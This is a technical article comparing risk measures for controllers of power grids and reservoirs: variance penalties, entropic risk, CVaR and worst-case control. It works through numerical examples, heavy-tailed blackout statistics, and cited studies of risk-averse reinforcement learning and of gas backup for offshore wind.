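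Variance reflects rare losses, as it correctly did for the bad days of voltage controller B. But a loss L with a small probability p adds only about pL² to the variance. A loss ten times as large adds the same amount if it is a hundred times as rare, and ordinary noise can add just as much. A controller can therefore lower its variance by making daily operation smoother, even if this adds a small chance of disaster.

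Most of the alternatives make this worse:

| Measure of spread | Gamble P | Gamble Q |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Semivariance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1 | 0.02 |
| Gini deviation | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Mean absolute deviation and Gini deviation both rate Q as 50 times *less* risky than P. They do not square the distances, so they don't exaggerate large gains, but they also give less weight to large losses. Semivariance ranks the gambles correctly, but it rates Q as only twice as risky as P. The ratio cannot be much higher, because semivariance never exceeds variance and is half the variance for any symmetric gamble.

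The threshold penalty can be larger for Q than for P if it rises steeply enough with the shortfall. With a threshold of 0, a penalty proportional to the shortfall averages 0.5 for P and only 0.01 for Q. If the penalty grows with the cube of the shortfall, it averages 0.5 for P and about 100 for Q. Baier and colleagues' method works with either kind of penalty. Conditional value at risk and entropic risk also put more weight on large losses.

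As with voltage controller B, none of these measures helps if the loss is missing from the data. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 simulated trials of Q will contain no loss.

### Blackout sizes have heavy tails

Gamble Q at least has a largest loss that the designer can write down. Blackouts come in all sizes, and researchers often describe the largest ones with a power law. Above some threshold, the probability that a blackout is larger than x falls in proportion to

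x^(−α)

With a *tail exponent* α of 1, a blackout twice as large is half as likely. Ahmad and Dobson (2025) state in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* that the standard deviation is infinite if α is 2 or less, and that the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less.

The longest-running evidence comes from reports to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the transmission grid. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analysed 22 years of these reports in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, after correcting the recorded size of four of the largest western blackouts. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) covers a later period. Ahmad and Dobson (2026) studied local networks in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with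 SALEDI*, using outage records from five US utilities.

| Source | Data | Measure of size | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carreras and colleagues | North America, 1984–2006 | Power lost | 1.16 (western grid 0.98, eastern 0.82) |
| Carreras and colleagues | North America, 1984–2006 | Customers disconnected | 0.82 (western grid 0.92, eastern 0.84) |
| *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* | US, 2002–2016 | Outage size | 1.30 |
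| Ahmad and Dobson, 2026 | Five US utilities | Customer minutes lost per event | 0.71 to 1.44 |

Every estimate is below 2, but some are less reliable than others. The power law fits the eastern figures for lost power poorly, and the exponent for US outages changes with the load on the grid. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, a separate analysis of North American data, found an exponent of 1. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) found that the number of separate outages in a large event also has a heavy tail.

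*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists exponents between 1.3 and 2.1 for North America, New Zealand, China, Norway and Europe. Several appear to be exponents of the probability density, which are one higher than the kind used in the table. Under either definition, nearly all imply an infinite variance.

Researchers disagree more about the mean. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that fitting a power law to all the data gives misleadingly low exponents, and that methods that focus on the tail clearly indicate a finite mean. But a finite mean requires only that α be above 1, so the variance could still be infinite. The paper also links the largest blackouts to the size of the cities they cut off.

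When the variance is infinite, the sample variance does not converge as more data is collected. With α = 1, the largest of n blackouts is typically about n times the threshold size, so it alone contributes about n times the threshold size squared to the sample variance. The sample variance therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of blackouts on record, and ten times as much data gives an estimate about ten times as large.

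No real blackout can exceed the whole grid, so the true variance must be finite. But the penalty then depends more on the engineer's guess at the largest possible blackout, which has never happened, than on all the recorded ones. With α = 1 and a maximum of 1,000 times the threshold, the variance is about 950. Raising the maximum to 10,000 times the threshold increases the variance to about 9,900, while the mean rises by only a third.

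Assuming a maximum event size does not make the data sufficient either. Ahmad and Dobson assumed that the worst possible event would leave every customer without power for a month. With that limit, the five utilities would need between 18,000 and 370,000 large events to estimate even the average size of a large event to within about 10%. The utility with the lightest tail, which serves a mainly urban area, has about 40 large events a year, so it would need more than four centuries of records. If its tail instead follows a lognormal distribution with the same maximum, about 17 years would be enough. Three of the other utilities would still need at least 46,000 events.

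A learning algorithm that penalises the variance of blackout losses would behave erratically, because batches of simulated runs without a large blackout would produce a small penalty, while a single large blackout would dominate the update. Utilities face the same problem with their standard reliability index, the average outage time per customer, and usually steady it by excluding major event days. A controller trained on the adjusted index would not be rewarded for preventing the worst events.

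Semivariance does not help because it still includes all the large losses. Mean absolute deviation and Gini deviation need only a finite mean, so they work in principle when α is between 1 and 2, but not when it is 1 or less. Conditional value at risk is also an average, and Ahmad and Dobson argue that engineers cannot usefully calculate it from records like these.

Ahmad and Dobson's solution is to average the logarithms of the sizes of large events. If sizes follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are both 1/α. About 100 large events are then enough for 10% accuracy. They combine this average with the frequency of large events into an index that needs 1.5 to 5 years of data.

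The index suits monitoring, its intended purpose, but the average logarithm would make a poor training objective. It treats a certain loss of 10 as equal to an even chance of losing 1 or 100, although the gamble loses 50.5 on average. An objective for a safety-critical controller should instead give large losses extra weight. Counting how often blackouts exceed a stated size avoids both problems, since each event counts once, but it ignores how far they exceed that size.

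### Steady output can hide falling reserves

A return can also be steady because it leaves out what is going wrong. For example, the variance of the return doesn't measure swings in reward within a run, which reward volatility does capture. *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) proposes two other measures of these swings. *Local variance* measures how far the rewards within a run stray from that run's average, and *hybrid variance* is low only if both local variance and the variance between runs are low.

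These measures detect unsteady rewards, but a falling reserve may not affect the reward until it runs out. Suppose a local grid is short of 10 megawatts for six hours and has a battery that holds 40 megawatt-hours. One controller covers the whole shortage from the battery. Customers notice nothing for four hours, then lose the full 10 megawatts for two. Another controller switches off 4 megawatts of water heaters from the start, so it uses only 36 megawatt-hours and the battery lasts all six hours. In a four-hour simulation, the first controller meets all demand without variation, so an objective with any penalty on unsteady supply favours it.

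Something similar may happen to a whole grid over years. Carreras and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that some measures that reduce small blackouts can make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay. They recommend managing blackouts of all sizes together. An operator who judged a controller by how steadily the grid ran in ordinary months could miss this increase in risk.

Designers can respond by penalising the variance of a safety variable, such as the load on a line or the pressure in a pipe, and including only the average return in the objective. If options A and B have the same effect on the safety variable, the controller then chooses B. The penalty also reacts to physical strain before customers lose supply. But it protects only the variables the designer has chosen, and the controller may move the fluctuations elsewhere. In Bienstock and Shukla's network, halving the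 variance on one line raised the total variance by 44%.

Variance is also the wrong penalty for a reserve. A battery that is always empty has no variance in its charge, so the penalty favors it over one that fills up before a storm. The designer needs a limit on the charge itself, or a penalty that applies only when the charge falls below a fixed threshold.

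## Criteria aimed at the worst outcomes

A variance penalty gives gambles P and Q the same score, although P can lose at most 1 and Q can lose 100. Three other criteria put more weight on large losses. *Entropic risk* averages the exponential of the loss. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages the losses in the worst runs, which make up a specified fraction of the total, and worst-case control minimises the largest possible loss. In the formulas below, L is the total loss over a run, so lower is better.

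### Entropic risk

The entropic risk of a loss is

(1/θ) log E[exp(θL)]

The designer chooses θ, and a larger θ gives large losses more weight. Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ returns the result to the units of the loss, so a certain loss of 10 has an entropic risk of 10 whatever the value of θ. When θ is small, a Taylor expansion gives

m + θσ²/2 + θ²κ₃/6 + …

where m is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ the third moment around the mean. The first two terms are the mean plus a variance penalty with λ = θ/2. If the loss follows a normal distribution, all the later terms are zero and the two criteria agree exactly. For gamble Q, the later terms soon dominate:

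| θ | Mean plus θσ²/2, both gambles | Entropic risk of P | Entropic risk of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 90.8 |

A rare loss starts to dominate when θ times its size exceeds the logarithm of one over its probability. For Q, that logarithm is 9.2 and the loss is 100, so the threshold is a θ of about 0.09. If the loss were a hundred times rarer, the threshold would rise only to 0.14.

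Entropic risk also avoids the perverse choices that a variance penalty can produce. In the earlier repair example, leaving the line broken means a certain loss of 10. The free repair attempt has an entropic risk below 10 for every θ, so the controller always tries the repair.

Ordinary dynamic programming works too, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Any loss the controller has already suffered multiplies every option by the same factor and so cannot change which is best. If c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, the Bellman equation is

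V(s) = min over actions a of { c(s, a) + (1/θ) log E[exp(θV(s′))] }

The battery controller from the earlier example would make the afternoon trade whenever θ is below about 0.68, whatever it earned in the morning. It would not change its plan at noon, so an engineer could test the policy it will follow.

### The link to robust control

Howard and Matheson introduced the exponential criterion in 1972 for systems with finitely many states. Jacobson's *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973) applied it to linear systems with quadratic costs. The best controller is still linear, but it depends on the covariance of the noise, so certainty equivalence no longer holds.

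The one-variable regulator from earlier shows why. When the shocks are normal with variance σ², the backwards calculation replaces V, the weight on the next squared deviation, with

V / (1 − 2θσ²V)

This is larger than V, so the controller corrects deviations more strongly. With both penalty weights equal to 1 and σ² = 9, the ordinary regulator corrects 62% of each deviation. The share rises to 71% at θ = 0.01 and 85% at θ = 0.02. At θ = 1/36, it reaches 100% and the denominator reaches zero. At this and higher values of θ, the exponential of the cost grows at least as fast as the probability of a large shock falls, so no controller has a finite entropic risk.

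Smith and Chapman (2021) write in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* that Whittle and colleagues extended the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, including to systems that the controller can observe only partially. Engineers have applied it to missile guidance, vehicle suspensions and satellite orientation.

Jacobson had also shown that these controllers are the same as the solutions of certain games. In the risk-averse case, the controller's opponent chooses the disturbances. The idea applies beyond linear systems. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use a known identity, which for losses is

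(1/θ) log E[exp(θL)] = max over models M′ of { E′[L] − D(M′, M)/θ }

Here M is the designer's model, and E′ is the average under a distorted model M′ chosen by an imagined adversary. The adversary tries to maximize the average loss minus a penalty for distorting the model. The penalty depends on D, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. A larger θ reduces the penalty for a given distortion. The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(θL), which makes the worst outcomes more likely.

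Voltage controller B has bad voltage for 105 minutes on 5% of days and for 5 minutes on the rest. At θ = 0.01, the adversary raises the share of bad days from 5% to 12.5%, which raises the average time with bad voltage from 10 minutes to 17.5. Subtracting the adversary's penalty of 4.3 minutes gives an entropic risk of 13.2 minutes, compared with 10.02 for controller A.

The identity also guarantees a limit on the harm from an inaccurate simulator, which a variance penalty does not. If bad days really occur 10% of the time, the divergence from the designer's model is about 0.021. Dividing that by θ and adding the entropic risk gives an upper limit of 15.3 minutes on the true average, which is 15 minutes.

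The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, entropic risk gives no protection against a type of failure that is missing from the simulator. Any model that gives such a failure positive probability has an infinite divergence from the designer's model, so the adversary never chooses it. Second, small errors accumulate, because the divergence between whole runs is the sum of the divergences at each step. An average divergence of 0.001 per step adds up to 8.6 over a month of five-minute decisions. With θ = 0.01, the limit on the average loss would then be 860 units above the entropic risk.

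Noorani and colleagues tested robustness on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained controllers with a pole length of 0.5 and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. They found the risk-sensitive methods more robust than the risk-neutral controller, which performed significantly worse when the length changed.

Smith and Chapman note that, for linear systems, the exponential-cost controller over an infinite horizon is equivalent to a particular H∞ controller. H∞ control is a form of robust control that limits how much a system can amplify any disturbance, without assuming a probability distribution for it.

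### Infinite risk and unstable learning

If the size of a blackout follows a power law, its entropic risk is infinite for every positive θ and every tail exponent, because exponentials grow faster than any power. Entropic risk is also infinite for a lognormal distribution, even though all its moments are finite. It therefore needs a lighter tail to be finite than the variance does, which for a power law is finite whenever the tail exponent is above 2.

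Setting a maximum blackout size makes entropic risk finite, but the maximum then determines almost all of it, so using the criterion is almost the same as planning for the largest blackout the engineer considers possible. With a tail exponent of 1, a maximum of 1,000 times the threshold size, and θ = 1 with losses measured in multiples of the threshold size, the entropic risk is about 986. Raising the maximum to 10,000 times the threshold size raises the risk to about 9,980.

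Entropic risk is also difficult to learn from samples. The logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of it, so many algorithms learn the average exponential instead. These exponentials quickly become too large or too small to store. With θ = 1, a return of 500 becomes e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in the common 32-bit format. With θ = −1, which makes a controller seek risk, the same return becomes e⁵⁰⁰, which is too large for the format.

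Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, demonstrated the problem on a similar pole-balancing task with θ set to 1, 0.1, −0.1 and −1. The value estimates and learning signals almost vanished in the two risk-averse settings and became orders of magnitude too large in the two risk-seeking settings. Only one of the four controllers learned to balance the pole well. The task's dynamics are not random, so attitudes to risk should have made little difference, and the failures were mainly numerical.

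Granados and Pacheco fix this by making the neural network output the exponent instead of the exponential. Training still compares two exponentials, eˣ for the estimate and eʸ for the target, and the size of each update depends on eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). They factor out the larger exponential, which leaves a number between −1 and 1, then rescale and clip the factor they took out. With these changes, all four controllers learned the task.

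A separate test on a 10-by-10 grid with a cliff used the older method of learning the exponential directly. With θ = 1, the controller took a longer path away from the cliff. With θ = 10, the numbers grew extremely large and the controller never reached its goal. Raising θ to account for rarer disasters may therefore produce a controller that cannot do its job.

Granados and Pacheco tested the new method on three simulated robots that could enter regions with noisy rewards. It learned to avoid those regions and outperformed an earlier entropic-risk algorithm on all three. By the end of training, it performed about as well as a method that penalises reward volatility, and better on the most complex robot. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their changes may not stabilise learning in every setting. The noise in these tests was frequent and averaged zero, so the results are little evidence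 of how the method handles rare disasters. Clipping might weaken its response to such disasters, because it limits the influence of extreme samples.

### The probability of staying safe

Operators often care less about the total loss than about whether the system ever leaves a set of safe states, such as those in which every line is below its limit. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) shows that maximising the long-run rate of survival inside such a set is an exponential control problem.

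Let d(x) be the probability that the next state is safe when the current state is x. The probability that the system is still safe after n steps is then

E[d(x₀) · d(x₁) · … · d(xₙ₋₁)] = E[exp(Σ log d(xₜ))]

where the average is over runs that move only between safe states, with the probabilities of those moves scaled up to sum to 1. Lin and colleagues maximise the long-run value of (1/n) times the logarithm of this quantity. The rate matters because small risks accumulate. With a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe set at each five-minute step, a grid would have a 0.02% chance of staying safe for a month. Raising that to 99% would require a risk of about one in a million per step.

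This criterion does not penalise spread, although Lin and colleagues call it risk-sensitive. If the accumulated hazard is −Σ log d(xₜ), the survival probability corresponds to entropic risk with θ = −1, and a negative θ favours spread. A policy with a 50% chance of survival in every kind of weather scores the same as one with a 90% chance in half of all weather and a 10% chance in the other half. Their method gets its extra caution from a different assumption.

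One approach divides control between a regular controller, which minimises the average operating cost, and an emergency controller, which maximises the survival rate. The emergency controller's design assumes that the regular controller will choose the most dangerous action available. Both learn by trial and error, but the emergency controller learns faster. The regular controller then minimises its cost as if the system will stay safe indefinitely.

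Lin and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with three unsafe cells and on a simplified model of a simulated car with 169 safe states. They trained each method with 100 random seeds and compared theirs with two existing algorithms for keeping a system in a safe set. Their controllers had no chance of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions in either test, while those from the other two methods had a high probability of doing so. Their controllers were also more likely to reach the goal.

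However, the emergency controller could choose a mode called Shield that blocked any move into an unsafe state. All the methods had access to Shield, so the comparison shows that the new algorithm learned to use it more reliably. It does not show how well the algorithm would work in a grid or plant where no emergency action is certain to succeed. The car test also broke an assumption behind the convergence proof, since some safe states could not be reached from others. The safety guarantee covers the policy that learning eventually approaches, but not the actions tried during learning or a policy produced by limited training.

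The survival rate also treats all unsafe states alike. If a controller could no longer stay safe, maximising the survival rate would give it no reason to choose a brief overload over a regional blackout.

### Conditional value at risk

Let q be the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that makes CVaR easier to minimise:

CVaR = min over s of { s + (1/q) · E[max(L − s, 0)] }

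The best value of s is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction, known as the *value at risk*. It is a quantile, so with q = 0.1 it is the 90% quantile. For voltage controller B, this quantile is 5 minutes. Only the 5% of days with 105 minutes exceed it, by 100 minutes each, so

CVaR = 5 + (1/0.1) × 0.05 × 100 = 55

Under controller B, the worst tenth of days is split equally between 105-minute and 5-minute days, so its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over that tenth, is 55 minutes. Controller A's CVaR is 12 minutes. CVaR therefore favours A, although the 90% quantile alone favoured B.

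CVaR can also be described as a game in which the adversary faces no penalty for changing probabilities but can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/q. With q = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of B's bad days from 5% to 50%, which again gives an average of 55 minutes. As with entropic risk, the adversary cannot introduce an event that has zero probability in the model.

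In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four requirements for a *coherent* measure of risk. CVaR meets all of them:

| Requirement | What it means for losses | Criteria that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A policy that never loses more than another has no higher risk | Mean plus variance |
| Translation invariance | A further certain loss of 1 raises the risk by 1 | None of those discussed here |
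| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every loss doubles the risk | Mean plus variance, entropic risk |
| Subadditivity | The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks | Mean plus variance, entropic risk, quantiles |

Monotonicity prevents a criterion from rejecting a change that reduces some losses and increases none. Subadditivity matters when an operator adds up the risks of several parts of a system. Suppose each of two independent lines has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. The 95% quantile is zero for each line, but the chance that at least one causes a loss is 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of their total is 100. An engineer who checked each line's quantile separately would conclude that there was no risk. CVaR at the same level is 80 for each line and about 103 for the two together.

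Coherence does not guarantee that CVaR will distinguish a disaster from ordinary noise:

| Worst fraction averaged | CVaR of gamble P | CVaR of gamble Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | about 10 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | about 100 |

Measured by CVaR, Q is very slightly safer than P at the 1% level but about ten times as risky at the 0.1% level. The ranking depends on the chosen fraction because CVaR averages Q's one-in-10,000 loss with the other outcomes in that fraction, most of which are small gains. A designer should therefore choose a fraction about equal to the probability of the rarest disaster that matters.

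The fraction also means little without knowing how long each run lasts. The worst 1% is one month in about eight years if each run lasts a month, and three or four days a year if each run lasts a day.

### Learning the tail

*Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole distribution of returns from each state, whereas ordinary methods estimate only the average. The learner combines each reward with the distribution it has estimated for the next state, and can then calculate CVaR or another risk measure from the result.

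*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to limit safety costs. The paper first shows why a limit on the average can fail. In its example, a controller makes two decisions, each time choosing to stay still or to move, and each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a safety cost of 1. The limit on the expected total cost is 1.95. A controller that moves 90% of the time meets this limit, with an average cost of 1.8, but in 81% of runs it moves both times and the total cost is 2, above the limit.

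Their algorithm limits CVaR instead. It learns the mean and variance of the future cost and assumes that the cost follows a normal distribution, which gives a simple formula:

CVaR = mean + k × standard deviation

The factor k is 2.67 for the worst 1% and 3.37 for the worst 0.1%. Yang and colleagues found that their method controlled risk better than methods based on the average. But assuming a normal distribution turns CVaR back into a penalty on spread. Gambles P and Q have the same mean and variance, so the formula gives both a CVaR of 3.37 at the 0.1% level, when the correct values are 1 for P and about 10 for Q.

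*Quantile regression* estimates a distribution without assuming its shape. The learner keeps a list of estimated quantiles and adjusts each one with an uneven penalty for errors. For the 95% quantile of a loss, an underestimate is penalized 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles where only 5% of losses exceed it. The number of quantiles limits how far into the tail the learner can measure. With 50 quantiles, each represents 2% of runs, and the highest is usually placed at the 99% point. Gamble Q still has a small gain at that point, so its disaster would not appear in the list.

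A more detailed model still needs data from the tail. In 10,000 simulated runs, only 100 are in the worst 1%, and only ten in the worst 0.1%. The other runs help to locate the edge of the tail but provide no information about the size of the losses beyond it. If 1,000 trials of gamble Q contain no disaster, as is likely, the estimated CVaR is a gain of 0.01 at every level. Yang and colleagues rejected direct sampling for long runs because it would take too much computation.

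Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, estimated the distribution of safety costs by smoothing the sampled values into a continuous curve. When they tested the method on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples from a skewed distribution, the CVaR estimate improved with more samples, but they warned that a larger sample may not make the estimated distribution much more accurate. The test distribution had a maximum of 1, so it was a much easier test than blackout data would be. In simulations of a mobile robot, adding a CVaR term led to fewer collisions and more successful runs than risk-neutral learning.

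### Whole runs and single steps

A designer can use *static* CVaR, which is applied once to the total loss of a run, or *recursive* CVaR, which is applied at every step to the loss still to come. The results can differ greatly. Suppose a run has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a loss of 10. The static version, which averages the total loss over the worst 10% of runs, gives about 28. The recursive version at the same level counts a loss at every step and gives 100, a total that occurs in one run in 10 billion.

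The recursive version is easier to optimise. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) derives a Bellman equation for a broad class of recursive risk measures and proves that a policy based only on the current state can be optimal. It also shows a connection to planning against errors in the model. But with the recursive version, an operator who asks for protection in the worst 10% of months can get protection against one month in 10 billion, and may pay far too much for it.

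The static version is easier to interpret but, like the mean-variance objective, is time-inconsistent. Bäuerle and Ott solved this problem in 2011 using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The designer first fixes s as a loss budget for the run. The controller then minimises the expected amount by which the total loss exceeds the budget, keeping track of how much remains. A computer repeats the calculation for different budgets and picks the best one. Smith and Chapman point out that the range of values for the remaining budget grows with the largest possible total loss, which makes the method harder to compute than entropic risk.

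The budget also affects how the controller behaves during a run. Once the loss exceeds the budget, every further unit counts equally, so the controller becomes risk-neutral. If the loss is too low to reach the budget, further losses do not count, so the controller has no reason to avoid them. Giving the average loss some weight in the objective corrects this indifference. In *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2026) developed learning algorithms for such mixtures and for other weighted averages of quantiles. They report that their controllers, which track accumulated reward, performed better than existing risk-sensitive methods in several kinds of task.

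Moghimi and Ku also warn about a common shortcut in distributional reinforcement learning, which is to choose the action with the best CVaR from the current state and repeat this at each later state. The resulting policy may optimise neither the static nor the recursive version of CVaR, because the worst 10% of outcomes from a later state are not the same as the worst 10% of whole runs. Engineers should therefore measure CVaR over complete test runs, whichever algorithm they use.

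The static and recursive versions of entropic risk differ only when future rewards are discounted, so entropic risk mostly avoids the choice between them. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) studies the recursive version, which controls risk at each step instead of over the whole run.

### The pure worst case

Entropic risk approaches the largest possible loss as θ grows, and CVaR does the same as q shrinks towards zero. Worst-case control minimises that loss directly. The designer specifies a set of possible disturbances, such as all wind speeds up to 40 metres per second, and the controller minimises the loss from the most harmful sequence in that set. This method uses no probabilities, so a wrong estimate of how often storms occur cannot affect the design.

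Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, consider designing for the worst case suitable when engineers know the limits of the disturbances with enough certainty, those limits do not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. They note that this approach has been very successful in aerospace. In a power grid, however, some sequence of failures may black out the whole grid whatever the controller does. The largest loss is then the same for every controller, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

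One formula connects the other three criteria. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, treat entropic risk and CVaR as members of a single family, the *optimized certainty equivalent*. For losses, it can be written as

min over s of { s + E[u(L − s)] }

where u is a penalty on the difference between the loss and a reference level s. The penalty u(x) = max(x, 0)/q gives CVaR, and u(x) = (exp(θx) − 1)/θ gives entropic risk. The mean plus λ times the variance comes from u(x) = x + λx². This last function rises again when x is below −1/(2λ), which is why a variance penalty can count an unusually good result as harmful. The other two functions never rise as the loss falls.

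The table compares the four criteria. The scores use λ = 0.5 for variance and the matching θ = 1 for entropic risk.

| | Mean plus variance | Entropic risk | CVaR | Pure worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer chooses | Risk weight λ | θ | Worst fraction q | Set of possible disturbances |
| Score of gamble P | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.00 at 1%; 1.00 at 0.1% | 1 |
| Score of gamble Q | 0.5 | 90.8 | 0.99 at 1%; about 10 at 0.1% | about 100 |
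| Can prefer a policy that is never better and sometimes worse | Yes | No | No | No |
| Extra state needed to optimise whole runs | Yes, the accumulated reward | No, without discounting | Yes, the remaining loss budget | No |
| Power-law losses with a tail exponent of 1.5 and no maximum | Infinite | Infinite | Finite, but hard to estimate | Infinite |
| Main weakness for rare disasters | Can rate them the same as ordinary noise | Depends heavily on the assumed largest loss | Misses them if q is too large or the sample too small | May not distinguish between policies |

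## What risk aversion costs and gains in power and water systems

A controller that avoids bad outcomes usually does somewhat worse on average, whichever criterion an engineer chooses. The *efficient frontier* is the best average attainable at each level of risk. Markowitz's efficient portfolios form such a frontier for investments. For any controller off the frontier, another controller would achieve a better average at the same risk.

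### Reading a risk weight off the frontier

Suppose an operator has three efficient ways to run a grid:

| Plan | Average cost, $ million a year | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 10.3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 11.2 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from A to B costs $0.3 million and removes 12 units of variance, or $0.025 million per unit. Moving from B to C costs $0.9 million and removes 3 units, or $0.3 million per unit. A controller that minimises average cost plus λ times the variance therefore chooses A if λ is below 0.025, C if it is above 0.3, and B in between. An operator who prefers B can set λ to 0.1, for example, without first deciding how much a unit of variance, measured in squared millions of dollars, is worth. If the plans form a continuous curve of average cost against variance, λ is the steepness of the curve at the chosen point.

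Smith and Chapman likewise describe the weight on variance as a price, but their simulations show that raising a risk setting does not always reduce risk. They used entropic risk to control a heater meant to keep a room between 20 and 21 °C for an hour. When the room started at 19.8 or 20 °C, more risk aversion lowered the variance of the cost and raised its average. When it started at 20.5 °C or warmer, the trade-off was negligible, and strong risk aversion raised both the variance and the average. In the superconductor study, too, the largest weight gave less steady returns than a smaller one. An operator should therefore draw the frontier from test runs of the finished controllers, starting from the conditions that matter.

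### Gas backup for offshore wind

In *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026) simulated a grid that relies on offshore wind, with 13 gas plants as backup. The plants can raise or lower their combined output by only 1.5 gigawatts an hour, so the operator must start raising it before knowing how far the wind will drop. The researchers fitted a model of demand minus wind power to hourly records from 2006 to 2020. Each hour's cost is fuel plus a charge, at 30 times the fuel price, for any unmet demand.

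Khojaste and colleagues' baseline plan minimises the average hourly cost. Two risk-averse plans minimise CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst 10% of hours in one plan and the worst 1% in the other. Minimising CVaR directly is hard. A general-purpose solver worked for a day on a version with only 24 time steps and still could not show that its answer was within 17% of the best. The researchers instead fixed the threshold in the CVaR formula, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and repeated the calculation with the threshold set to each possible hourly cost.

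CVaR applied to single hours treats ten separate one-hour outages like one outage of ten hours, although the long outage spoils food and strains hospitals. The researchers therefore also tried plans that kept the risk-neutral objective and added a limit on lost supply, including limits on consecutive hours. They tested every plan on 17 years of data, of which the last three, 2021 to 2023, came after the data used to fit the model. Grouping their yearly results into those two periods gives these changes from the risk-neutral plan:

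| Plan | Lost supply, 2006–2020 | Total cost, 2006–2020 | Lost supply, 2021–2023 | Total cost, 2021–2023 | Lost supply in the worst year, GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4,251 GWh | – | 3,239 GWh | – | 1,749 |
| Shortages in at most 0.5% of hours | −22% | +1.7% | −48% | −6.9% | 1,009 |
| Limit on average lost supply | −22% | +2.6% | −68% | −9.5% | 665 |
| No three hours of shortage in a row | −7% | +1.5% | −22% | −2.6% | 1,396 |
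| No two hours of shortage in a row | −17% | +4.1% | −75% | −9.0% | 617 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of hours | −38% | +13.7% | −91% | +0.2% | 485 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of hours | −74% | +37.8% | −99% | +23.6% | 223 |

Protection was expensive in the years used to fit the model. In the later years, the risk-neutral plan failed badly, and the plan for the worst 10% of hours avoided 91% of the risk-neutral plan's lost supply at almost no extra cost. The plans with limits avoided only 22% to 75% of that loss, but they cost less than the risk-neutral plan. The risk-neutral plan was therefore far from the frontier on data not used to fit the model. Khojaste and colleagues do not explain what changed in 2021, and three years are too few to establish a pattern. But one would expect this result if the spare capacity that a cautious plan keeps running also absorbs errors in the model.

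The same paper models a hydropower reservoir in New Zealand's Waitaki catchment, where the operator decides each week how much water to release and how much fuel to burn. Under the risk-averse plans, the operator burned fuel while the reservoir was still fairly full, which saved water for the dry winter. In wet months when the lake was high, however, a small change in the water level could greatly change the split between water and fuel. The researchers suspect that numerical sensitivity caused this. They give no figures for the reservoir's costs or shortages and do not test the plans on a particular drought.

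### Putting a value on lost supply

A grid operator can measure risk in megawatt-hours of lost supply instead of variance. The slope of the frontier between cost and risk is then the extra cost of avoiding one more megawatt-hour of lost supply. The operator can compare this with the *value of lost load*, an estimate of what an interruption costs customers per megawatt-hour.

Subtracting the charge for lost supply from Khojaste and colleagues' totals leaves the fuel cost. In the 2006–2020 tests, moving from the risk-neutral plan to the plan for the worst 10% of hours took about 156 extra megawatt-hours of gas generation for each megawatt-hour of supply saved. Moving from there to the plan for the worst 1% took about 264. If fuel costs $50 per megawatt-hour, as in the reservoir model, the two steps cost about $7,800 and $13,200 per megawatt-hour saved. An operator who valued lost supply at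 $10,000 per megawatt-hour would therefore take the first step but not the second. To set λ for a variance penalty, the operator would train controllers at several values of λ, add each controller's fuel cost to the value of its lost supply, and keep the one with the lowest total.

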